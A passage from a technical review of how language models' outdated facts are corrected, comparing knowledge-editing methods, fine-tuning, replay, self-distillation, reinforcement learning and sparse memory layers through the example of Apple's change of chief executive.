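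After all 500,000 WikiBigEdit updates, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 72.4 per cent of the edited questions, up from 24.9 per cent before editing, and 66.9 per cent of reworded ones. Its score on questions about facts the edits were not supposed to affect also rose, from 38.9 to 53.8 per cent. Protecting old knowledge should only keep that score level. Perhaps training on half a million short answers also taught the model the form of answer the test expects, which would inflate the other scores too.

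Ma and colleagues report that removing the rescaling caused a dramatic collapse. But in the Mistral 7B test where they give figures, accuracy without it was 39.13 per cent, against 39.14 per cent for the unedited model, so the model had barely changed. In that test, rescaling mattered because it let the edits take effect, not because it prevented damage.

The tests of general abilities also covered far fewer edits than the headline results. Scores on five language tasks stayed close to the original model's up to 30,000 edits, or 300 changes to the weights. These tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, are easier than the mathematics and general knowledge questions that O'Neill and colleagues used. The scores don't show whether a model could still reason well after 2 million edits.

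Teaching facts through connected text may also help over a short series of edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) used stories to edit Qwen3 in five successive batches. The model's recall of earlier batches declined modestly and the model did not collapse, but five rounds are too few to compare with the longer tests.

Keeping corrections outside the weights avoids the accumulation. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, store each correction as text and train a small separate model to select the ones relevant to each question. Their method, LightEdit, then lowers the probability of the first token of the language model's old answer. On zsRE, LightEdit answered 94.8 per cent of reworded questions correctly and left 99.7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions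 unchanged. In the same lifelong test, MEMIT gave no right answers and ROME about 3 per cent. The language model never changes, but every answer now depends on finding the right correction.

### Correcting the same fact twice

Some facts need more than one correction. If Apple appoints a successor to John Ternus as chief executive, the weights may hold three competing answers: Tim Cook from the original training, Ternus from the first correction and the new name from the second. Each correction may mainly add to the score of its own answer, as ROME edits seem to do. In that case, when the second correction fails for some wording of the question, the model would answer Ternus if the first correction still works for that wording, and Cook if it doesn't.

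Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained models on three updates, in order, to real facts that had changed repeatedly, such as who heads Amazon. With ordinary LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B learned the updates 97.5 per cent of the time, but its forgetting rate for other facts it had learned was 55.3 per cent. With their own method, CoRSA, the figures were 98.0 and 27.5 per cent. Models can therefore accept repeated revisions of a fact, but they forget many of the other facts learned in the same LoRA addition.

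They did not report which older version came back when an update failed, or whether the second revision was harder to make than the first. In another experiment, they corrected one set of facts, trained the model on a different set, and counted how often the old answers to the first set returned. With LoRA, the old answer returned in 11.5 per cent of cases in Llama and 17.1 per cent in Qwen3-4B. CoRSA reduced this to 3.7 and 7.7 per cent. But this experiment corrected each fact in the first set only once, so each had only one old answer that could return.

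Most tests of sequential corrections don't change the same fact more than once. Gupta and colleagues deliberately never edited the same subject twice, and O'Neill and colleagues used twenty separate facts. There appears to be no good published measurement of what happens to a fact's first and second answers when a third replaces them.

Such a test could compare a model taught all three answers in order with one taught only the first and last, using reworded questions to check whether the middle answer interferes. It would also need to distinguish an outdated middle answer from a mistaken one, because the model should still give an outdated answer for the period when it was correct, but should not give a mistaken answer for any date.

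## Do corrections survive when the model is retrained and released again?

Suppose a developer releases a model that answers "Tim Cook" when asked who Apple's chief executive is. After John Ternus takes over, the developer edits the model's weights so that it answers "John Ternus". The second release is this edited model with further training, for instance in writing code. The third is a new model trained from scratch on a fresh copy of the web.

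Training for the second release can disturb the edited weights even if the training data never mentions Apple. The third release doesn't inherit those weights, so it has to learn about Ternus from its training text, much of which still describes Cook as Apple's leader. Between releases, operators may put the correction in their prompts, but those prompts can go out of date too. The models' answers also spread across the web and can end up in later training data.

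### Later training for other purposes

Cheng and colleagues tested whether edits survive later fine-tuning in 254 configurations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. MEND uses a small trained network to convert an example of the new fact into a change to the weights. Most of the later training used commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 zsRE edits for which the model gave the new answer before and after this training.

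| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

In Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 93.23 per cent to 50.45 per cent after LoRA training and to 24.36 per cent after full fine-tuning, although the paper calls the LoRA drop the largest. The order was reversed in GPT-J, where LoRA removed about one in seven edits and full fine-tuning removed almost none.

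MEMIT's success in GPT-2 XL even rose slightly after full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made in the same batch can block each other, and that later training sometimes removes the blocking edit. For example, one edit was meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After further training, it answered "English".

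Larger batches of edits were often more fragile. LoRA training lowered MEMIT's success in GPT-J by 10 points after 100 edits and by 30 points after 10,000. AlphaEdit's corrections were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's success by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit making its changes in directions that the model's stored knowledge barely uses. They argue that later training can overwrite these directions freely because doing so doesn't affect the loss. This explanation is incomplete, because plain gradient descent changes a feed-forward matrix only along directions that the training examples activate. So either the new examples do use those directions, or changes elsewhere in the model stop the edit from working.

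In most of the six comparisons the paper reports, edits survived less well after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than after training on commonsense questions. Training the second release to write code might therefore damage fewer edits than training it on an encyclopedia, but the study didn't include code.

### Edited facts and original facts

Any further training can make a model forget something, so the losses might not be specific to edits. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. They trained the edited models further on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions with answers. They first removed any training text that shared an important word with the tested facts, to keep the comparison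 fair.

About 80 per cent of the original facts survived the editing, and later training hardly changed that figure. Edited facts generally survived later training less well. However, edits made with MALMEN, a method similar to MEND, lasted about as well as original facts under three of the four kinds of training. ROME's edits survived better than other methods' edits when the later training used short factual statements like the edits themselves, but did badly with the other kinds of text. A question-answering test on Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

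Further training can undo an edit even when the edited model gives the new answer a high probability. GPT-2 XL originally gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.258 as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and a ROME edit replaced it with "Apple" at 0.992. After two passes through the web text, the model's first choice was "Intel", at 0.247, followed by "Nokia" and "Google". Cheng and colleagues found a similar case in which an edit changed a model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and further training changed it to London.

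A developer who checks the second release only for the return of "Tim Cook" would miss failures like these, because the model might name the head of another company. Wen and Zhang take the rarity of the original answer as a sign that ROME erases old facts well, but researchers have used masks and learned prefixes to recover many such answers from edited models.

### Protecting the edited layers

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether freezing the edited layers during later training protects the edits. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after layer 40. The edits survived as well as the original facts did, but training took longer to reach the same standard and the frozen layers could learn nothing new.

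After making 1,000 AlphaEdit corrections to Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers and trained all the others. Success still fell from 100 to 60.3 per cent. One possible reason this differs from Wen and Zhang's result is that Wen and Zhang kept the whole path up to the edit unchanged, while Cheng and colleagues' training could change layers before the edited ones. Those earlier layers help produce the key that triggers an edit, so changing them can stop the edit from being triggered even though it is still intact.

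Cheng and colleagues also report that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them, but this comparison looks mistaken. They give Llama 2's success rate after training all layers as 90.55 per cent, which is GPT-2 XL's figure in the main results. The main results for Llama 2 are 52.40 per cent with LoRA and 56.90 per cent with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. If those are the right figures, training all layers removed at least as many edits as training only some.

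### Several rounds of training

Both studies stopped after one round of later training, and a model that stays in use may go through several. As an illustration, assume that every round removes the same share of the surviving edits, independently of the rounds before. Cheng and colleagues report that LoRA training undid 25.27 per cent of the successful edits when they had made 10,000 AlphaEdit corrections to GPT-J. At that rate, the share left after three rounds would be

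(1 − 0.2527)³ ≈ 0.42

The loss in that experiment may have been larger. The overall success rate fell from 89.81 to 49.97 per cent, so at least 44 per cent of the successful edits later failed, unless the two measures define success differently. Three losses of that size in a row would leave about 17 per cent of the successful edits.

Assuming independence could make either estimate too pessimistic, because edits that survive the first round may be more likely to survive later ones. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, the edits that lasted tended to have common answers, such as "English" or "piano", while those that were lost tended to have rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. That pattern would make an edit whose answer is a name like John Ternus less likely to last. The developer also has some control over the loss, since O'Neill and colleagues found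 that a fact's survival depended mainly on how they trained later facts.

### Old pages in new training data

The third release starts with fresh weights, so it doesn't keep the edit. Cook became Apple's chief executive in 2011, and fifteen years of web pages describe him in that role. A training set with a recent cutoff can include the news about Ternus and still consist mostly of older text.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how old models' knowledge is. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and found which month's versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models predicted the 2019 versions best. New web crawls contained many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates missed copies with small differences.

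Models trained on the Pile, an older public collection of text, matched the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The Pile's creators had given that copy three times its normal weight, so the results in *Dated Data* suggest that a developer can make up for old pages by repeating the newest version of a source.

Repetition matters because models tend to learn which names appear together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how many documents in the Pile mention both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. GPT-J, trained on the Pile, named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. In 38 per cent of its errors, GPT-J gave a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did.

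This leaves most of the errors unexplained, and a correlation alone can't show that frequency is the cause. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides more direct evidence by retraining a model from saved checkpoints with some documents replaced. Adding documents that mention a fact's subject and answer together improved accuracy on that fact and hardly affected others. Frequency also predicts recall closely on average. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of a correct answer reached 0.93 in the OLMo model.

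An individual fact can go against this trend. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts between checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. The model forgot roughly 5 per cent of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times between checkpoints, and learned roughly 8 per cent of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. The third release may therefore learn about Ternus even if more pages are about Cook, but this is more likely if the developer adds pages that name Ternus.

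### When the weights hold both names

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of the same fact, which none of those frequency studies did. It tested four open-weight base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 8,746 real changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including 208 changes of chief executive. When the question contained no date, the models assigned a higher probability to the earlier office-holder in 53 to 54 per cent of cases.

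In many of these cases, the model showed little sign of knowing the newer name, so Hossain and colleagues kept only the changes for which the newer name was reasonably probable when the question included a date. Among these, 4.1 to 10.3 per cent were conflicts, in which the model favoured the old name without a date and the new name with one. Only heads of state had higher conflict rates than chief executives. The sample contains only known changes, so these rates don't show how often users would encounter the problem.

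Putting a date before the question made the newer name more likely than the older one in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflicts. An instruction to give the most up-to-date answer did so in only 15 to 42 per cent. The first range probably overstates how well dates work, because a case counted as a conflict only if another dated wording had already made the newer name more likely. The test also compared the probabilities of only those two names. When the models wrote freely, no method consistently produced the newer one.

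If the third release has learned both names, it may answer "As of December 2026, who is Apple's chief executive?" more reliably than the same question without a date. Developers can't easily add the date only for the facts that need it, because the classifier that Hossain and colleagues trained to spot conflicts did little better than chance. It would be more practical to put the date in every prompt.

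### Reliable sources can be out of date

Frequency would matter less if models learned more from trustworthy text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in two stages, mainly with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about those people, along with definitions saying which alias meant which person. Each definition began with one of two random codes, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

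In the next stage, the model saw only true definitions of new aliases. It later answered questions about these people better when their definitions carried the code that had been reliable before. The effect was small, though stronger in larger models. It was also inconsistent, since the model did even better with definitions that carried a completely new code when it was asked directly whom an alias stood for.

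This kind of learning may not help with facts that change. When 95 per cent of the first code's definitions were true, the model absorbed its false ones better than the second code's true ones. If a newspaper called Cook Apple's chief executive in a 2020 profile and later reported the handover, a model that had learned to treat the newspaper as reliable would absorb both claims.

Repetition can also outweigh credibility, at least in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred claims from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to those from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference.

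### Meeting the same documents again

If a developer continues training the same weights instead of starting afresh, each cycle brings back some pages the model has already seen. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles, one at a time, and went through the series five times in the same order. The model's predictions of the first article got worse as it trained on others, as expected, but began to improve again from about the sixtieth article. In the second pass, before it reached the first article again, the model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

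This recovery did not occur when Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles on each pass. Their evidence suggests that the model learns to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so training on one also improves its predictions of those next to it. They measured how well the model predicted each article's text, but did not test whether it knew the facts in the article.

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so this effect may seldom appear in practice. If a developer fed in corrections in a fixed cycle, some of the lost ones might return before the model trained on them again. But the effect doesn't depend on whether an article is current, so it could also bring back an old profile of Cook.

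### Moving corrections from the prompt to the weights

Between releases, an operator can put "John Ternus is Apple's chief executive" in the system prompt. The developer may later want to move such corrections into the weights, for example by context distillation, so they don't take up space in every prompt. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests another method on a long series of texts.

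For each passage, their version of Qwen2.5 7B names up to ten of its 28 layers. LoRA training then writes the passage into those layers only. Beforehand, Wang and colleagues had trained the model to choose layers that took in a new passage without lowering its accuracy on earlier ones. They tested it on 100 passages from SQuAD, with these results in per cent:

| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
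|---|---|---|
| Original model, no passages | 28.17 | 28.17 |
| One LoRA update after another | 13.70 | 1.30 |
| Always training the last ten layers | 28.78 | 20.10 |
| Layers chosen by the model | 35.40 | 20.46 |

The method did far better than ordinary LoRA updates applied in sequence. But by the end of the series, the model correctly answered fewer questions about the earlier passages than the original model, which had never seen them. Choosing which layers to update gave almost no better retention than updating the last ten. The passages didn't contradict what the model knew, whereas a correction would also have to replace an old answer.

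The results were better for a single long document, which the method wrote into the weights in pieces. For documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model answered 42.3 per cent of questions correctly after this update, 38.0 per cent with the full text in its prompt instead, and 32.5 per cent with neither. For documents about twice as long, the advantage over the full prompt shrank to 1.5 points. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only 40 documents in the first group and 20 in the second.

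### Prompts that outlast the facts

A correction in the prompt can also go out of date and cause errors. After Apple announced in April 2026 that Ternus would replace Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September, the news might have led a model with web search to call Ternus chief executive too early. An operator could reasonably have added "Apple's chief executive is still Tim Cook" to the system prompt. That line has been wrong since 1 September. If it is still there when the operator switches to a newer release, it can make the model name Cook even if it would otherwise have answered correctly.

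Experiments with false sentences suggest that this risk is serious, since most of the current models tested usually follow such a sentence when it stands alone. The popularity effect in *Memory vs. Context?* suggests that a recently changed fact may be especially vulnerable. A new release's training data will include far fewer pages about Ternus's appointment than about Cook's fifteen years in the job, so a false sentence may easily override what the weights hold about the appointment.

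Dating the correction should help. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models given conflicting evidence followed the more recent source fairly consistently. They responded less well to labels marking which source was more reliable, and they usually did best when the newest evidence came last. However, that test compared two pieces of evidence in the same prompt. A dated line in a system prompt may conflict with undated information in the weights, and the model also needs today's date to detect that the line has expired.

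The operator could instead write, "Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive until 1 September 2026, when John Ternus takes over." This sentence gives the right answer both before and after the handover. It would still need replacing when Ternus leaves, so operators have reason to check old corrections each time they adopt a new release.

### The model's answers as training data

A new web crawl includes some text generated by earlier releases of the model. Any answer from the first release that named Tim Cook as the head of Apple could have ended up on a web page. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. Rare content tends to disappear first, and errors accumulate. The usual reply is that developers can prevent this by keeping real data alongside the generated text.

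For a fact that has changed, the real data must also be recent enough. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the mixture matters. The numbers are invented because Cheng and colleagues, Wen and Zhang, Hossain and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each studied one stage of a train-deploy cycle, and none followed a correction from one release to the next.

Leave the edit aside, and suppose that the developer trains every release from scratch. Half of the text about Apple's leader comes from the previous release and half from people, and 80 per cent of the human text names Ternus. Each model learns to give a name the same probability as its share of the training text. If q is the share of the previous release's answers that name Ternus, the next release gives him a probability of

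P(Ternus) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q

The first release always says Cook, so q starts at zero. What happens next depends on how the models choose their answers.

| Release | P(Ternus) if models sample their answers | P(Ternus) if models always give the likelier name |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With sampling, the second release gives Ternus in 40 per cent of its answers, and these become part of the third release's training data. If the models always output the likelier name, the second release gives Cook every time, as the first did. Every later release is then trained on the same mixture, so the error never goes away, even though four-fifths of the human text is correct.

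In this example, raising the human share from a half to two-thirds would solve the problem, because the second release would give Ternus a probability of 0.53 and name him. Human text from before the handover would not help, though. An archive of old web pages, kept to guard against model collapse, includes fifteen years of text that supports the old answer. If only 30 per cent of the human text named Ternus, the model would still name Cook even without any generated text in its training data.

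## Which update methods change outdated facts and keep the rest?

A developer preparing a new release wants the model to name John Ternus as Apple's chief executive and to answer other questions as it did before. The two aims conflict, because anything that holds a model near its old answers also holds it near the outdated ones. Suppose training on the Apple question minimises

loss = −log P(Ternus) + β × KL(original model, updated model)

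The second term penalises any change in the answer, and β sets its strength. If the original model gave Ternus a probability of 0.10 and Cook 0.90, the loss is lowest when

P(Ternus) = (1 + 0.1β) / (1 + β)

Without a penalty, training moves the probability of the new answer towards 1. With β = 1 it stops at 0.55, and with β = 10 it stops at 0.18, so the model still answers "Tim Cook". A penalty that covers only other questions, like PopAnchor's, doesn't limit the correction in this way, but the developer has to choose which questions to cover.

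When Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose which of its own layers to update, they put the same trade-off into the reward:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average accuracy lost on earlier passages

Here λ sets the weight given to forgetting. The formula suits passages that add to one another. For a correction, the second term would have to exclude the overridden fact, or training would penalise the model for no longer naming Cook.

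### Eight methods, one set of changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight update methods on Qwen3-8B. The team used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and from the first day of each of the next three months. Each pair of consecutive copies supplied 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing, so the model went through three rounds of updates. The team used another 50 facts, which stayed the same throughout, to check what else the model lost.

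The paper tests for what it calls "catastrophic memorizing", a model's inability to update an outdated fact while keeping the rest of its knowledge unchanged. A model that never changes an answer fails this test, even though it completely avoids catastrophic forgetting.

Two methods change only the prompt. GEPA repeatedly revises the system prompt, tests each revision and keeps the best, while ACE maintains a list of notes. Ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and SDPO, change the weights. GRPO and SDPO have the model write several answers and train it towards the better ones. The last two methods compress text. Cartridges trains a block of stored internal activity that the software loads before each question, and In-place TTT temporarily adjusts some weights as the model reads.

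GEPA learned more of the changes than any other method. Its score on changed facts was 0.18 in the first round and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The tests that guided its revisions included changed facts but no stable ones, so a revision could damage the stable facts without being penalized. Self-distillation learned the changes poorly, and its score on stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts, peaking at 6.2 in the second round, with no matching loss on stable ones. Cartridges and In-place TTT barely affected either score.

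These scores are low, and even GEPA got only about a quarter of the changed facts right. Each score is the share of attempts in which the answer had enough words in common with the correct one. Each test had 50 questions, so GEPA's loss on stable facts amounts to three questions, and GRPO's average gain to less than one. The study tested only one model.

The methods that trained weights on question-and-answer pairs made one pass through each round's 500 facts, in about 16 steps. That is very little training compared with the 24 varied examples per fact that O'Neill and colleagues used, or the thousands of documents in Slocum and colleagues' procedure. The paper also lists the training and test facts separately. If no changed fact was in both sets, the weight-based methods were never trained on the answers they were tested on, and their gains must have come from something else, such as learning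 the expected form of an answer.

An appendix further weakens the result for self-distillation. Many differences between Wikipedia copies reflect formatting rather than changes in the world, so the team built a cleaner version of the test. They kept only kinds of fact that can clearly change and used a language model to reject cosmetic edits. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, self-distillation no longer lost accuracy on stable facts, but it didn't learn the changes either. GRPO again did best, reaching about 0.22 on the last round's changed facts with no loss on stable ones. SDPO also reached 0.22, with a mild loss, while the original model scored 0.17. GRPO's gain came in the third round, after a dip in the middle, whereas in the first version it peaked in the second. With so few questions, the difference in timing may be due to chance.

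The self-distillation in this study also differs from the published method, in which the teacher is the same model with an example of the right answer in its prompt. The Berkeley team used the model from the previous round as the teacher, which pulls the student towards the answers it gave before. On the Apple question, that teacher would favour Cook. The same pull helped when the team trained the model on three unrelated skills in turn, where nothing needed replacing. Self-distillation was the only method that finished that training with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

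### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for GRPO's mild side effects. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. When the models performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept more of their earlier abilities than those fine-tuned on supplied answers.

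They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best was the KL divergence between the original and updated models' answers to the new task's questions. To test this thoroughly, they trained a small network to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 per cent in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent in the small network.

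Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it trains on answers the model already produces. When several answers are right, it tends to settle on those closest to the model's original behaviour. Fine-tuning on supplied answers can pull the model towards right answers it would rarely have given. When the team fine-tuned the small network on the set of right answers closest to its original ones, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

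Corrections leave less room for such a choice. The question of who runs Apple has one right answer, and any method that makes the model reliably answer "Ternus" has to move most of the probability from the old name to the new one. Reinforcement learning can still keep the model's usual wording around the name, but it can't make that shift smaller. Shenfeld and colleagues tested skills but not changed facts.

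Reinforcement learning also needs the model to produce the new answer at least occasionally. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all of them are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing. With eight answers per question, at least one names Ternus 57 per cent of the time if his probability is 0.10, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it is 0.001.

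GRPO may therefore suit facts the model has partly learned, such as a name that appears only in its latest training text. If a name is absent from its training text, a developer would first need another way to introduce it. GRPO also needs reliable grading. When the Berkeley team had models predict share prices from company reports, where luck decides many outcomes, accuracy under GRPO fell on both past and future years.

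### A teacher that has read the correction

Self-distillation introduces the new answer through the prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of context distillation in which the teacher's prompt for each question includes an example of a good answer. Because the student trains on answers it writes itself, the method should share some of reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting, without needing a grader.

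In a test with examples of tool use, the teacher's answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68, about half the 1.26 that ordinary fine-tuning produced. The teacher solved every problem when it had the example and 42 per cent of them without it.

To teach Qwen2.5-7B new facts, the team trained it on questions about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's cutoff. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right in every detail and the percentage right on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

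| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Continued training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The largest advantage is on indirect questions, where corrections often fail. (The paper calls fine-tuning's result there low, but its table gives 80 per cent.) However, the original model answered none of these questions correctly and presumably had no firm conflicting answers to replace. On invented facts that did contradict general knowledge, O'Neill and colleagues found that distillation on the student's own answers retained less than ordinary fine-tuning on the same varied prompts. The published evidence for self-distillation is therefore much stronger for adding facts than for replacing them.

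The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model uses its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points, respectively. Student models sometimes copied the teacher's phrasing, opening with "Based on the text" when they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

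### Why replay works

Replay mixes earlier or general data into new training, and it is the most common defence against forgetting. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, studied mathematically why it works, using a transformer with a single layer. In their account, the model stores facts as frequencies, recording for each token which answers tend to go with it. Continued training moves these frequencies towards those of the new text, wherever they started. With replay, they settle instead at

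(1 − α) × frequencies in the old text + α × frequencies in the new text

where α is the new text's share of the mixture. Old facts now form part of the state that training moves towards, so they don't depend on training stopping early.

The main alternative is to penalise changes to the weights, with the largest penalties on those that mattered most for earlier learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that this slows forgetting without changing where training ends. They argue that such a penalty could protect what the model associates with a token only if every weight involved were important, and that some always have an importance close to zero. Their conclusion applies to penalties on weight changes, whereas the penalty in the Apple calculation was on the model's answers and did change where training ended.

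Tests of the theory used two small multi-layer models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 120,000 invented biographies. The models learned five-sixths of the people first and the rest later. A penalty on weight changes slowed the forgetting of facts about the first group but didn't change the final result. Replaying earlier biographies preserved a substantial amount of this knowledge, even when they made up only a tenth of the training text. Replaying one biography for each person also worked better than replaying two for half of them, so a developer with limited space should cover many facts briefly.

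Most users of open-weight models don't have the original training text to replay. Wang and colleagues' method, STOC, has the model generate a substitute before training begins. STOC selects the snippets of new text that receive the most attention in the model, and the model continues them using what it learned earlier. When replay text made up half the training text, Pythia gave the right first token for 56 per cent of the old facts with STOC and 19 per cent with randomly chosen snippets. When replay text made up a tenth, STOC's figure fell to 22 per cent, although freezing the first six layers raised it to 45 per cent. On real facts from zsRE, STOC improved retention by only about three points over training with no replay.

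All the later biographies described new people, so the replayed text never contradicted the new text. When the new text corrects an old fact, replay can bring back the error. If half of the text about Apple's leader is new and names Ternus, and the other half is replayed and names Cook, the formula gives each name a probability of 0.5. STOC may be especially prone to this because it prompts the old model with pieces of the new text. Given a snippet such as "Apple's chief executive", the old model would probably write "Tim Cook". A developer would need to search the replay data for facts that the update replaces, and either remove them or add dates to them.

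### Changing a few memory slots

Another approach avoids changing the weights that hold other facts. This is hard in an ordinary transformer, which uses the same matrices for every fact. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. At each token, the model reads only the slots whose keys best match its current activations, 32 for each of four heads.

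Training then changes only the slots that the new fact uses much more than ordinary text does. For each slot, the score is

share of the new batch's reads × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches for which the model read the slot. If it read the slot for all 1,000, the logarithm is zero and the slot ranks last, however often the model reads it for the new fact. If it read the slot for only ten, the logarithm is about 4.5. For single facts, Lin and colleagues updated the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

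Lin and colleagues used a sparse update method to teach a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 quiz facts, one after another. The model's score on NaturalQuestions then fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent after LoRA and 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, and it learned the new facts at least as well as with those methods. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, a more elaborate training algorithm. With plain gradient descent, the other two methods caused less forgetting, but the model also learned less. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still caused the least forgetting when all three used AdamW. They did not test corrections to facts the model already held.

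Few released models have such memory layers, but a developer can add them. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to a small Qwen model. The new layers first train on 50,000 assistant replies while the rest of the model stays fixed, and later training changes only selected slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also adds memory layers to existing models and reports fast learning with little forgetting. A different way of scoring the slots retained more when the new task gave a weak training signal, so the best scoring method depended on the task.

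The best evidence that a separate memory can handle contradictions comes from a different design, in which the model looks up a stored vector for each short run of tokens, such as "of Apple", and feeds it into the main network. Some recent models use this design, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed only these vectors in LongCat-Flash-Lite. The method first finds the shift that makes the model give the new answer across several wordings of a fact. It then divides the shift among the phrases in those wordings, with a larger penalty on changes to short or common phrases.

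For example, suppose one wording contains two phrases and needs a total shift of 1. If the penalty is 1 for the common phrase and 0.1 for the rare one, the method changes the common phrase by about 0.08 and the rare one by about 0.83. The total, about 0.92, is slightly less than 1, but most of the change is in the phrase that rarely appears in other questions.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits, applied in successive batches, the model gave the new answer on 99.5 per cent of edited prompts and 97.0 per cent of paraphrases. It scored 85.2 per cent on neighbouring facts, down from 86.8 before editing. The best competing editor that changed the main network scored 67.1 per cent on paraphrases and 63.5 on neighbouring facts. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks. The largest drop was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

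When Cai and colleagues switched off the changes for one fact, the model on average favoured the original answer again. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes did not have this effect. The old fact therefore survives in the rest of the model, and a developer can largely undo a single correction, although facts that share a phrase also share the change made for that phrase. Corrections are less reliable when a paraphrase contains none of the fact's updated phrases. Only about 2 per cent of test paraphrases were of this kind, but they accounted for half of the paraphrase failures.

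### Keeping the correction outside the model

An external store, such as Jung and colleagues' LightEdit, leaves the weights untouched. LightEdit supplies the stored correction in the prompt and adjusts the scores for the answer's first token, much as context-aware decoding does:

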